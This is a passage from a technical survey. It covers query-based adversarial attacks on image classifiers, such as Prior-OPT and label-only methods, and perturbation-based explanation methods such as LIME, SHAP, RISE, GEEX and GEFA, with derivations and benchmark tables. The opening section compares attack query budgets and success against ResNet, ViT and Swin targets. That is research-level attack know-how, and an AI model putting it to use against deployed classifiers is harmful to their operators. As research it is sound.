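| | 20,000 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.5 |

Prior-OPT is clearly the best for untargeted attacks on Inception v4 with 5,000 queries or more. At 1,000 queries it needs a better starting point, and using an adversarial example made on the surrogate reduces its average from 49.3 to 22.9, slightly below the best of the 11.

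The claim that it significantly outperforms all 11 methods is too broad. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, it does worse on both networks than Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. With the convolutional ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it also falls behind Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on ViT, a transformer, from 5,000 queries on. In theory, however, one surrogate should help whenever $\alpha^2$ exceeds about $2/(\pi d)$, a cosine of about 0.002 for images of this size. As with P-RGF, surrogate errors that recur at every step could explain the gap between theory and results, as could errors in the binary searches.

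Additional surrogates help most when they resemble the target. On the Swin transformer, Sign-OPT reached an average of 9.9 after 10,000 queries, and Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 alone reached 9.6. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, brought the average down to 4.9, and five surrogates brought it to 2.6. Prior-OPT also did best against adversarially trained ImageNet networks when it had two adversarially trained surrogates. Those surrogates had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the targets, which made the test favourable to the attack.

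Choosing the number of random directions involves the same trade-off as choosing between SurFree and CGBA. On the Swin transformer, Prior-OPT made faster progress at first with fewer directions per step, but ended with smaller perturbations when it used more.

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Geometric methods developed for label-only attacks have since proved useful in score-based attacks, which had made little use of the decision boundary's shape. *GSBA^K*, the score-based attack that outperformed Square Attack under tight $\ell_2$ limits, shares its first author with *CGBA* and follows the boundary in a similar way.

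A label-only attack finds a starting direction and then refines it, and researchers in 2026 are still looking for ways to make both stages more efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) focuses on refinement, with a more efficient way to estimate the gradient's sign and approximate the best direction of descent. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on finding directions for targeted attacks, and uses the diversity of those directions to guide the search. Targeted attacks have the most room for improvement, since even the best one in the tests by Ma and colleagues left an average perturbation of 10.8 on Inception v4 after 20,000 queries. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) aims for consistent results as well as low query counts.

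Label-only attacks still often take up to tens of thousands of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which considers them the most realistic threat because they require the least information. Those queries are very similar to one another because the attacker has to keep testing images close to the same boundary.

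## 2016 to 2021: explanations by perturbation are shown to estimate a smoothed gradient

Researchers developed query-based methods for explaining models largely separately from the work on attacks. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, published between 2016 and 2018, hide random parts of an input and record how the output changes. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proved that a method closely related to LIME estimates the smoothed gradient, which attackers also estimate from random directions.

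### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one input by a linear function of a few recognisable parts. For text, the parts are words. For an image, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. With $M$ parts, the method works as follows:

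1. Draw a random mask $z$, a list of $M$ ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it. Removed superpixels become grey.
2. Query the model with the masked input $x_z$ and record the output $f(x_z)$.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear function $b + w \cdot z$ to the outputs by minimising
$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - b - w \cdot z\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, x_z)^2}{\nu^2}\right).$$

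The weight $\pi(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between the masked input and the original grows, at a rate set by the width $\nu$. The fitted coefficient $w_j$ is the attribution for part $j$. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and refits the function using only those parts. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$.

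If removing a feature sets it to zero, each feature of $f(x) = x_1^3 + 2x_2^2 - 3x_3$ at $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$ contributes the same amount to the output whichever others are present. A linear fit to the masked outputs is therefore exact, with weights $w = (1, 0.5, -1.2)$, while the gradient is $(3, 2, -3)$. The two differ because each weight measures what a feature adds compared with its absence, rather than the output's sensitivity to a small change in that feature.

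Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples, could explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by an Inception network took about ten minutes. In tests on product reviews, they used 15,000 samples and classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler method, which removed words one at a time, did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the output unchanged.

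"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, also describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose weights that make the regression return Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Let $f(S)$ be the output when only the features in a set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which the $M$ features could arrive:

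$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$.

In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For the patient with both, adding the first symptom raises the score by 5, and adding the second lowers it by 3. Each symptom is added first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1, which is the average of 5 and −3. The two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

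Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value with no features present, missing features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, without the sparsity penalty, and gives a mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $M$ features the weight

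$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The full and empty masks have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output exactly on both.

In the sickness example, LIME could give a very different answer. If its weights fall so steeply that the mask that removes both symptoms hardly counts, each symptom gets a coefficient of −3, because removing either one alone raises the patient's score from 2 to 5. Each coefficient is correct for a single removal, but the two do not add up to the score.

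Exact Shapley values for $M$ features require the output for all $2^M$ masks, so KernelSHAP samples masks. Lundberg and Lee treated each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit as a feature and used 50,000 samples, about 64 per pixel. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already compared this kind of regression with averaging over random feature orders. On two decision trees, one using only 3 of 100 features, regression with a penalty was much more accurate than averaging.

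Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from other data. This assumes that the features are independent.

### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues, who also devised the deletion score, wanted pixel-level maps without superpixels. Their method, RISE, starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, crops it to 224 by 224 at a random position, and multiplies the image by the resulting mask $m$. The attribution for pixel $j$ is the average of $N$ masks, each weighted by the model's score for the masked image:

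$$a_j = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\,m_{k,j}$$

Here $p = \tfrac12$ is the probability of keeping a cell, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of two images. The result approximates the model's average score when pixel $j$ is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this interpretation does not account for the enlargement, which leaves some pixels only partly hidden.

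Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on the network VGG16 and 8,000 on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.108 for RISE and 0.122 for LIME. LIME used only 1,000 samples, so part of RISE's advantage may come from its larger query budget. On VGG16, the scores were 0.098 for RISE and 0.101 for LIME, a gap hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs of RISE. On both networks, RISE did better than sliding a 64-pixel grey square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which takes about 441 queries.

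### What grouping pixels saves and loses

These methods are affordable on photographs because they score a small number of groups instead of individual pixels.

| Method | Features | Queries | Queries per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, photographs | Superpixels, number set by the user | 1,000 in the RISE comparison | Depends on the number of superpixels |
| KernelSHAP, digits | 784 pixels | 50,000 | 64 |
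| RISE, VGG16 | 49 grid cells | 4,000 | 82 |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 49 grid cells | 8,000 | 163 |

At 64 queries per pixel, a 299-by-299-pixel photograph would take about 5.7 million queries. At the image-moderation price of $2.40 per 1,000, these would cost roughly $13,700, compared with $19 for 8,000 queries. Another reason not to mask pixels independently, according to Petsiuk and colleagues, is that small changes scattered over the image can sharply alter the model's confidence, as they do in an adversarial example.

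A group's score can hide the contributions of individual features when they offset each other. In the three-feature example, masking $x_1$ and $x_3$ together gives a score of −0.2, although their separate contributions are 1 and −1.2. An attacker who perturbs tiles can ignore such cancellation as long as the attack succeeds, but it introduces an error into an explanation.

The boundaries between groups of pixels also affect the explanation. Cai and Wunder (2024) point out in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* that superpixels follow edges in the image, and that edges and contours are among the features networks use. A boundary along an edge can split such a feature between two superpixels, so the explanation misses part of it or includes irrelevant pixels. RISE avoids fixed boundaries by shifting its masks at random, but each mask changes gradually over cells 32 pixels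 wide, so the average blurs details much smaller than a cell.

Some model behaviour cannot appear in such a map. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing one superpixel leaves the rest of the photograph sepia, so no single region explains the label.

### The equivalence theorem

To connect perturbations with gradients, Agarwal and colleagues studied a variant of LIME that they called Continuous LIME, or C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to every feature instead of masking some of them, then fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares. The perturbed inputs $a$ have mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

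$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(a) - b - w \cdot a)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w \cdot x$. Substituting this value leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w \cdot (a - x)\big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}\,f(a) - 2\,w \cdot c + w^\top \Sigma\, w,$$

where entry $i$ of the vector $c = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ is the covariance between feature $i$ and the output. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $-2c + 2\Sigma w$, which is zero when

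$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients at the perturbed inputs, converges to the same vector. Agarwal and colleagues proved this with Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables which states that $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ completes the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = w$$

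If the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $a = x + \sigma u$ and the shared explanation becomes $\mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma u)\,u]/\sigma$. This is the right-hand side of the Gaussian smoothing identity, so SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the attackers' NES estimator all converge to the same vector. In the three-feature example with $\sigma = 0.5$, that vector is $(3.75, 2, -3)$. Only the first entry differs from the gradient, because smoothing the cubic term adds $3\sigma^2$ to it.

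When queries are limited, NES and C-LIME differ as Gaussian averaging and linear interpolation do. NES can estimate the gradient roughly from one pair of queries, but C-LIME's regression has no unique solution with fewer than $d + 1$ queries.

### What the theorem leaves out

C-LIME is simpler than the usual version of LIME. It requires continuous features and fits them directly, whereas LIME's standard software first divides each numerical feature into ranges. C-LIME also weights all samples equally. Because it has no sparsity penalty, it gives a score to every feature that matters.

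The missing distance weights are the easiest of these differences to repair. If LIME's exponential weights are applied to Gaussian samples, using Euclidean distance, the product of the two is another Gaussian with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma'$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2}{\nu^2}$$

The weighted regression therefore also targets a smoothed gradient, with smoothing radius $\sigma'$.

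Agarwal and colleagues considered a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which changes the solution to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. If the noise is independent across features and has the same variance in each, this penalty shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The effect of the lasso step in standard LIME is not this simple.

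The theorem does not cover masks, although half of its proof does. The regression formula holds for any distribution of perturbations, so if each part is kept independently with probability $p$ and all masks have equal weight, the coefficients are

$$w_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_j, f(x_z))}{p(1-p)}.$$

For such masks, the RISE score of part $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_z)] + (1-p)\,w_j$, so RISE and an unweighted LIME would rank the parts in the same order. But Stein's lemma applies only to Gaussian perturbations, so these covariances need not equal an averaged gradient.

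Images do not fit the Gaussian assumption perfectly either, because pixel values have limits. Noise at SmoothGrad's usual settings, such as 20% of the pixel range, pushes a black pixel below the permitted minimum half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples are meaningless and add noise to the map. If a service clips invalid values before classifying an image, the model no longer receives Gaussian perturbations, so the equality between C-LIME and SmoothGrad becomes approximate.

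### How many samples the explanations need

Agarwal and colleagues also derived how many samples bring each explanation within a distance $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, it is enough for SmoothGrad to evaluate

$$n \ge C\,\frac{G^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

gradients, where $C$ is a constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, a sufficient number of queries is

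$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\; \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|_2,\; \|x\|_2,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

The number of gradients grows with $\ln d$ and the number of queries with $d \ln d$. For Inception v3, $\ln d$ is 12.5 and $d \ln d$ is about 3.4 million, before multiplying by the other factors. The difference is mostly because one gradient evaluation returns $d$ numbers and one query returns a single output.

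Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and both can be loose. SmoothGrad's average squared error is at most $G^2/n$ in any number of dimensions, because it is the variance of an average of $n$ independent vectors of length at most $G$. Its formula depends on $\ln d$ because the proof treats each feature separately. C-LIME's bound becomes infinite as $\|x\|_2$ approaches zero, although moving the origin has no effect on a regression with an intercept.

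The experiments used much smaller inputs than photographs. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on simulated data with 2 features, online shopping records with 11, and Polish companies' bankruptcy records with 15. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations after as few as 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds suggest. The two methods' explanations agreed sooner when the noise was smaller, although the bound for C-LIME grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to their worst-case analysis. Convergence was slower for a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

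These results give little evidence of how the number of queries grows with $d$. A hundred queries for 15 features is almost seven per feature, and at that ratio Inception v3 would need about 1.8 million queries. The evidence from images is better for SmoothGrad. *AdaptGrad* shows that SmoothGrad's map settles after about 50 to 70 gradients, close to the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues had judged sufficient by eye.

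Averaging also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues derived a bound of $G\Delta/(2\sigma)$ on the difference between the limiting explanations of inputs a distance $\Delta$ apart, but the constant $\tfrac12$ is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. Replacing $\tfrac12$ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, corrects the bound, which still does not depend on $d$. In the experiments, explanations of neighbouring inputs became more alike as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 perturbations, sooner than C-LIME.

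### Masks and noise measure different things

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended the comparison to eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They showed that each method fits a linear function to the model near the input, but that the methods differ in how they perturb the input and how they measure the fit. Under Gaussian noise, C-LIME matches the model's outputs and SmoothGrad matches its gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP match outputs under masks. Integrated Gradients matches gradients while scaling the whole input between zero and its full value.

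The eight explanations share this description but can still differ. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, methods that add noise recover the weights $w_i$, while methods that mask or scale the input recover the products $w_i x_i$. The third feature of the running example has a weight of −3 and a value of 0.4, so the two groups give it scores of −3 and −1.2. Masking can also fail to detect a feature's influence. If the output depends on $\sin(x_i)$ and $x_i = \pi$, setting the feature to 0 changes nothing, because the sine is zero at both values.

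Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. No explanation of this type is therefore accurate everywhere for a model that is far from linear.

Han and colleagues tested the methods on data about life expectancy, with 20 features, and home-equity loans, with 24. For a neural network with three hidden layers, SmoothGrad agreed closely with the plain gradient, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients gave similar explanations to one another. The methods based on masking or scaling identified unimportant features best when the test set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise. The deletion score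 also sets pixels to a constant, which may explain why Integrated Gradients scored slightly better than SmoothGrad on ImageNet.

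## From 2023: explanations built on the attacks' estimator

The 2021 theorem showed that C-LIME, a simple variant of LIME, converges to the same vector as the NES estimate in a black-box attack. Cai and Wunder later built an explanation method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), from that estimate. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. GEEX follows the procedure of Integrated Gradients but estimates the gradients from queries.

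### GEEX

GEEX starts from the NES estimate, also called the search gradient. Attackers use it to estimate the gradient of a loss, while Cai and Wunder use it to estimate the gradient of the model's output $f$ for the class they want to explain.

Used alone as an explanation, this estimate has the same weakness as the plain gradient: a feature gets almost no credit where the function is flat. Extra queries do not help, because the slope there really is close to zero. GEEX therefore takes the formula for Integrated Gradients and replaces the true gradients with estimates $\hat g$ at $s$ points on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

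$$a = (x - x') \odot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \hat g\Big(x' + \tfrac{j}{s}(x-x')\Big)$$

This version forces the user to divide a fixed query budget between points on the path and samples at each point. With too few points, the sum is a crude approximation to the integral. With too many, each gradient estimate is very noisy. Cai and Wunder therefore merged the two sums, giving each of the $N$ queries its own position $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 and its own Gaussian noise $\sigma u_k$:

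$$a = \frac{x-x'}{N} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{f\big(x' + \alpha_k(x-x') + \sigma u_k\big)}{\sigma}\,u_k$$

A short calculation shows why merging helps. Let $G(\alpha)$ be the smoothed gradient at position $\alpha$. If the positions are uniformly random, the average of the terms in the merged sum is exactly $\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, so the error from using a few fixed points disappears. The variance of entry $j$ is

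$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\text{average sampling noise at a fixed position} + \mathrm{Var}_\alpha\,G_j(\alpha)\Big).$$

The separate sums have only the first term. But that term contains the squares of all $d$ gradient entries, because every entry of a random-direction estimate picks up noise from all the others. The second term involves only entry $j$, so it is negligible for an image.

### Reusable and smoothed masks

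The noise $\sigma u_k$, which Cai and Wunder call a mask, does not depend on the image, so they can generate one set of masks and reuse it for every image and baseline. This reduces computing time but not the number of queries, since the model still has to process each noisy image. It also makes more elaborate sampling practical. GEEX samples masks in mirrored pairs, as NES does.

For large images, Cai and Wunder also blur each mask slightly, so that neighbouring pixels change together, and then rescale it to keep the noise equally strong. On ImageNet they used a 5 by 5 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels. If the gradient varies slowly from pixel to pixel, this filter improves the gradient estimate as much as making six times as many queries would.

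Blurring also changes what GEEX estimates. When the noise has covariance $\sigma^2 C$, Stein's lemma gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(\text{mask}, f\big) = C\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f],$$

so the estimate converges to a blurred gradient. Cai and Wunder acknowledge that smoothing violates the estimator's assumption of independent noise, and recommend it only for high-dimensional inputs.

### The properties of GEEX

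Cai and Wunder set out to prove that GEEX has five properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Insensitivity: a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same outputs get the same explanation.
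- Linearity: the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations.

They state that these properties hold only with enough samples. Linearity and implementation invariance, however, hold for any number of samples if the masks and positions stay the same. Insensitivity depends heavily on the budget. With 2,500 mirrored pairs and a roughly linear model, the estimated gradient entry for an ignored pixel has a typical error of $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{2{,}500}$, or 2% of the gradient's length. A typical entry of the true gradient is 3.6% of that length for a 784-pixel digit, so most of the important pixels stand out. For Inception v3 a typical entry is only 0.19%, so without mask smoothing, the error on an ignored pixel is about ten times as large as a typical true entry.

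Completeness also needs correcting, because even with unlimited samples the attributions add up to $F_\sigma(x) - F_\sigma(x')$, the change in the smoothed output. The proof relies on the estimate converging to the gradient of $f$ itself, but the argument for this is invalid because it multiplies both sides of an inequality by a factor that may be negative. The function $x_1^3 + 2x_2^2 - 3x_3$ is a counterexample. At $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$, with a baseline of zero and $\sigma = 0.5$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0.5, -1.2)$, which adds up to the true change of 0.3. GEEX converges to $(1.75, 0.5, -1.2)$, which adds up to 1.05. Cai and Wunder's proof of sensitivity has the same gap because it relies on completeness.

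The gap shrinks as $\sigma$ decreases, but GEEX uses strong noise. Cai and Wunder set $\sigma$ to 1.0 for grey images and 0.3 for ImageNet, while Ilyas and colleagues used 0.001 in their NES attack. An attacker needs the slope near the current image, whereas strong noise shows what happens when features disappear, which is closer to what an explanation should measure.

### Deletion scores

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format, and on Inception v3 for ImageNet. GEEX, LIME, RISE and the raw gradient estimate each used 5,000 queries per explanation. The baseline was a black image for the two greyscale datasets and a blurred copy of the input image for ImageNet.

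Their deletion score runs in the opposite direction to that of Petsiuk and colleagues. With $x^{(i)}$ as the image after the removal of its $i$ highest-scored pixels, it is

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(1 - \frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right),$$

so higher is better. They removed pixels in two ways, by setting them to their baseline values and by replacing them with Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have access to true gradients:

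| Data | Replacement | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Raw estimate | LIME | RISE | GEEX | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Baseline | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.910 | 0.947 | 0.309 |
| | Gaussian | 0.845 | 0.942 | 0.852 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.370 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.838 | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.935 | 0.357 |
| | Gaussian | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.834 | 0.809 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.429 |
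| ImageNet | Baseline | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.400 |
| | Gaussian | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.743 |

GEEX scored higher than the other query-based methods in every test. On the grey images it also scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients, which Cai and Wunder attribute to its smoother approximation of the path integral. On ImageNet it scored lower than Integrated Gradients, as the noise calculation would suggest, but the gap narrowed as they increased the number of queries.

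The ImageNet results show two ways an explanation can fail. With baseline replacement, SmoothGrad and the raw estimate both score slightly below random deletion. SmoothGrad uses true gradients, so estimation error cannot explain its low score. With Gaussian replacement, SmoothGrad scores 0.856 and the raw estimate only 0.729. Both methods target a smoothed gradient, so this gap is consistent with noise in the estimate from using too few queries for so many pixels.

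A mismatch of signs may explain the failure with baseline replacement better than flat regions of the function, which Cai and Wunder blame. Flat regions should also hurt SmoothGrad under Gaussian replacement, where it does much better than random. In a linear model, resetting pixel $i$ to its baseline lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which is the score that Integrated Gradients gives the pixel. The gradient $w_i$ has the same sign as this score only where the pixel is brighter than the baseline. Visible pixels are always brighter than a black baseline, but a blurred copy is darker than the image in some places and brighter in others. With a blurred baseline, deleting pixels in order of their gradients therefore raises the output about as often as it lowers it. This would also account for the high scores of SmoothGrad and the raw estimate on grey images.

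The factor $x - x'$ may therefore account for part of GEEX's own score. With a blurred baseline, this factor is largest at edges and fine textures, so those pixels would tend to rank high even if the gradient estimate were pure noise. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by $x - x'$ alone, which would separate the two effects. The improvement with more queries shows that the estimated gradient also contributes.

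Deletion tests also have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues noted: the damaged images differ from those the model was trained on. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on images without their highest-scored pixels. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that this distorts the results in another way, because pixels with negative scores survive the deletion and the retrained model can learn to recognise the object from them. They propose keeping the highest-scored pixels instead and retraining only the model's last layer. GEEX's figures come from deletion tests without retraining.

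### Likelihood-ratio saliency

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, derived the same estimator from the likelihood-ratio method, which researchers had used to train neural networks without backpropagation. The method multiplies each output by the slope of the noise's log-density. With Gaussian noise, this gives the NES estimate without paired sampling. They prove that the average of these products is the smoothed gradient, including for other kinds of noise, provided that the output times the noise density vanishes far from the image. They then insert the estimate into existing explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients.

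To reduce the variance, Zhang and colleagues add noise only to a randomly placed rectangular block of the image in each query. Noise from pixels outside the block no longer affects the estimate, and they prove that the variance falls for every pixel. But their comparison holds constant the number of times each pixel receives noise. If a block covers each pixel with probability $r$, the block version therefore uses $1/r$ times as many queries, or ten times as many when blocks cover a tenth of the image.

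At equal numbers of queries, the advantage disappears for a roughly linear model. If the gradient is spread evenly, a block contains a share $r$ of its squared length, but only $rn$ of the $n$ queries perturb any given pixel. With paired sampling, the variance is then about

$$\frac{r\,\|g\|_2^2}{rn} = \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{n},$$

the same as with noise everywhere. Without pairing, blocks make matters worse, because the useless term that pairing would cancel now averages out over fewer samples per pixel. Blocks could still help with strongly nonlinear models, since each query changes less of the image.

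Zhang and colleagues evaluated their maps on ImageNet with deletion and insertion tests, and used them to guide adversarial attacks. They also applied the method to GPT-Vision, a commercial model that answers questions about images in text. A text answer has no class score to differentiate, so they suggest measuring how much its meaning changes when the image changes.

Another drawback of noise is that the perturbed images look like nothing in the training data. In *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate a gradient from queries and use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to restrict it to changes that keep the image realistic. They use the result for both attributions and counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that show what would have changed the model's decision.

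### GEFA and Shapley values

Adding Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels but not for words or categories. In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) therefore estimate the gradient in a proxy space instead of the input space, which lets them explain any model, whatever its input type. They show that the resulting path method gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values, so the estimates equal the true values on average.

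The connection is easiest to derive with a proxy space that has one probability per feature. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and keep each feature $i$ independently with probability $p_i$. The expected output $V(p)$ is a smooth function of these probabilities, even if the features are discrete, such as words. Its slope in $p_i$ is the average change in output when feature $i$ is added to the other features that were kept.

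Now raise all $M$ probabilities together from 0 to 1, as Integrated Gradients moves all pixels together from the baseline to the input. At position $\alpha$, the features present other than $i$ form a particular set $S$ with probability $\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{M-|S|-1}$. The integrated slope is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_{S} \left(\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{M-|S|-1}\,d\alpha\right)\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

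and the integral in brackets equals $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$, the weight in the Shapley value. In the sickness example, where either symptom alone scores 5 and both together score 2, the slope for fever at position $\alpha$ is $5 - 8\alpha$. Its integral is 1, the Shapley value of fever.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) had already related Shapley values to gradients integrated over several paths. It also proved that the choice of path makes no difference when each feature contributes separately to the output, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ only when features interact.

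Estimating the slope from queries uses the same logarithm step as the Gaussian smoothing identity. With $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, the log-probability of a set has the slope $(z_i - \alpha)/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, so

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[v(S)\,\frac{z_i - \alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value and the average covers both random positions and random sets. This is GEEX's merged sum with switches in place of noise. Unlike GEEX, it has no smoothing radius that could shift the average.

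Used directly, the formula can have infinite variance, because the weights grow without limit near the ends of the path. The remedy is to average the weight over all the positions that could have produced the same set. Each possible set size is then equally likely, and the weight becomes

$$\frac{M+1}{|S|} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad -\frac{M+1}{M-|S|} \ \text{ if } i \notin S.$$

For the sickness score, the calculation for fever is:

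| Symptoms present | Probability | Score | Weight for fever | Score times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Fever | 1/6 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Cough | 1/6 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| Both | 1/3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is again 1.

Every GEFA query contributes to the scores of all the features, whereas traditional sampling methods compute marginal contributions, so the difference between two outputs informs the score of only one feature. Cai and colleagues argue that this wastes information, and report that GEFA gives better explanations than such methods across a variety of settings. But subtracting two similar outputs cancels most of what they share, as paired sampling does in an attack. The weighted formula above keeps the whole output, so it can be noisier when each feature contributes little.

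### How many queries a Shapley estimate needs

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, bound that noise. With equally likely set sizes, their sample-reuse estimator has exactly the weights derived above. They prove that its variance is at most of order $B^2 \ln M / m$, where $m$ is the number of queries and $B$ is the largest absolute output. Summing the squared weights over all sets gives the constant:

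$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \le \frac{2B^2}{m}\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1M\right)$$

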